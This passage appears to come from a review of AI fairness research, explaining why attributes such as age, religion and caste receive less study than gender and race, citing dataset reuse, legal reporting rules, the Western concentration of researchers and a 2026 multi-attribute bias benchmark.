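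Newer benchmarks generate combinations of attributes automatically. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserts several attributes into the opening of a short article, has a model continue it, and has another model rate the bias from 0 to 99. Before inserting the attributes, it uses a model to remove impossible combinations of age and role, such as a five-year-old grandmother. This filter is sensible, but the model is instructed to be strict. It might reject a 75-year-old apprentice as implausible and so delete cases that test for ageism, so people should check what it removes.

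### Why some groups receive less attention

Researchers tend to study the attributes that existing datasets record. Many papers in Ghosh and Wilson's review cite the availability of large datasets with gender labels as their reason for studying gender. Relying on these labels also limits how they study it, as 138 of the 151 papers on gender considered only men and women. Three datasets (Adult, COMPAS and German Credit) accounted for 64% of the 280 dataset uses that Simson and colleagues recorded. Developers have good reason to reuse the same data when comparing a new method with earlier ones, but this leaves the same gaps in the research.

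The law partly explains which kinds of bias are overlooked. In the United States, mortgage lenders must report applicants' race but not their religion, so researchers have data on one but not the other. European privacy law restricts data on religion and ethnicity more than data on age, so it can't explain why old age is overlooked. A more important reason may be that the anti-discrimination laws Simson and colleagues reviewed give age weaker protection.

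Where researchers work also influences whom they study. In 2023, Ali Akbar Septiandri and colleagues examined 128 papers from FAccT, a leading conference on AI fairness, that involved human participants. All the participants came from Western countries in 84% of the papers, and from the United States in 63%. The 15 datasets that Le Quy and colleagues describe are similarly concentrated, with eight from the United States, six from Europe and one from Taiwan.

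This helps explain why race can be one of the most studied attributes while *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* describes ethnicity, religion and caste as understudied. Simson and colleagues, who all work in Europe, say they first thought of consulting European and North American law, so they added human rights documents from Africa, the Arab states and Southeast Asia to counter this.

Bias against older people may be overlooked partly because they have less influence over the research and are less likely to know that an algorithm has affected them. Stypinska cites a Norwegian survey in which 74% of people over 70 had no awareness of algorithms, compared with 15% of people in their thirties. Someone who doesn't know that software ranked their job application is unlikely to complain about the ranking. Few of the annotators who decide what counts as prejudice are older people. For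 example, students reviewed *BanglaBBQ*'s questions on age.
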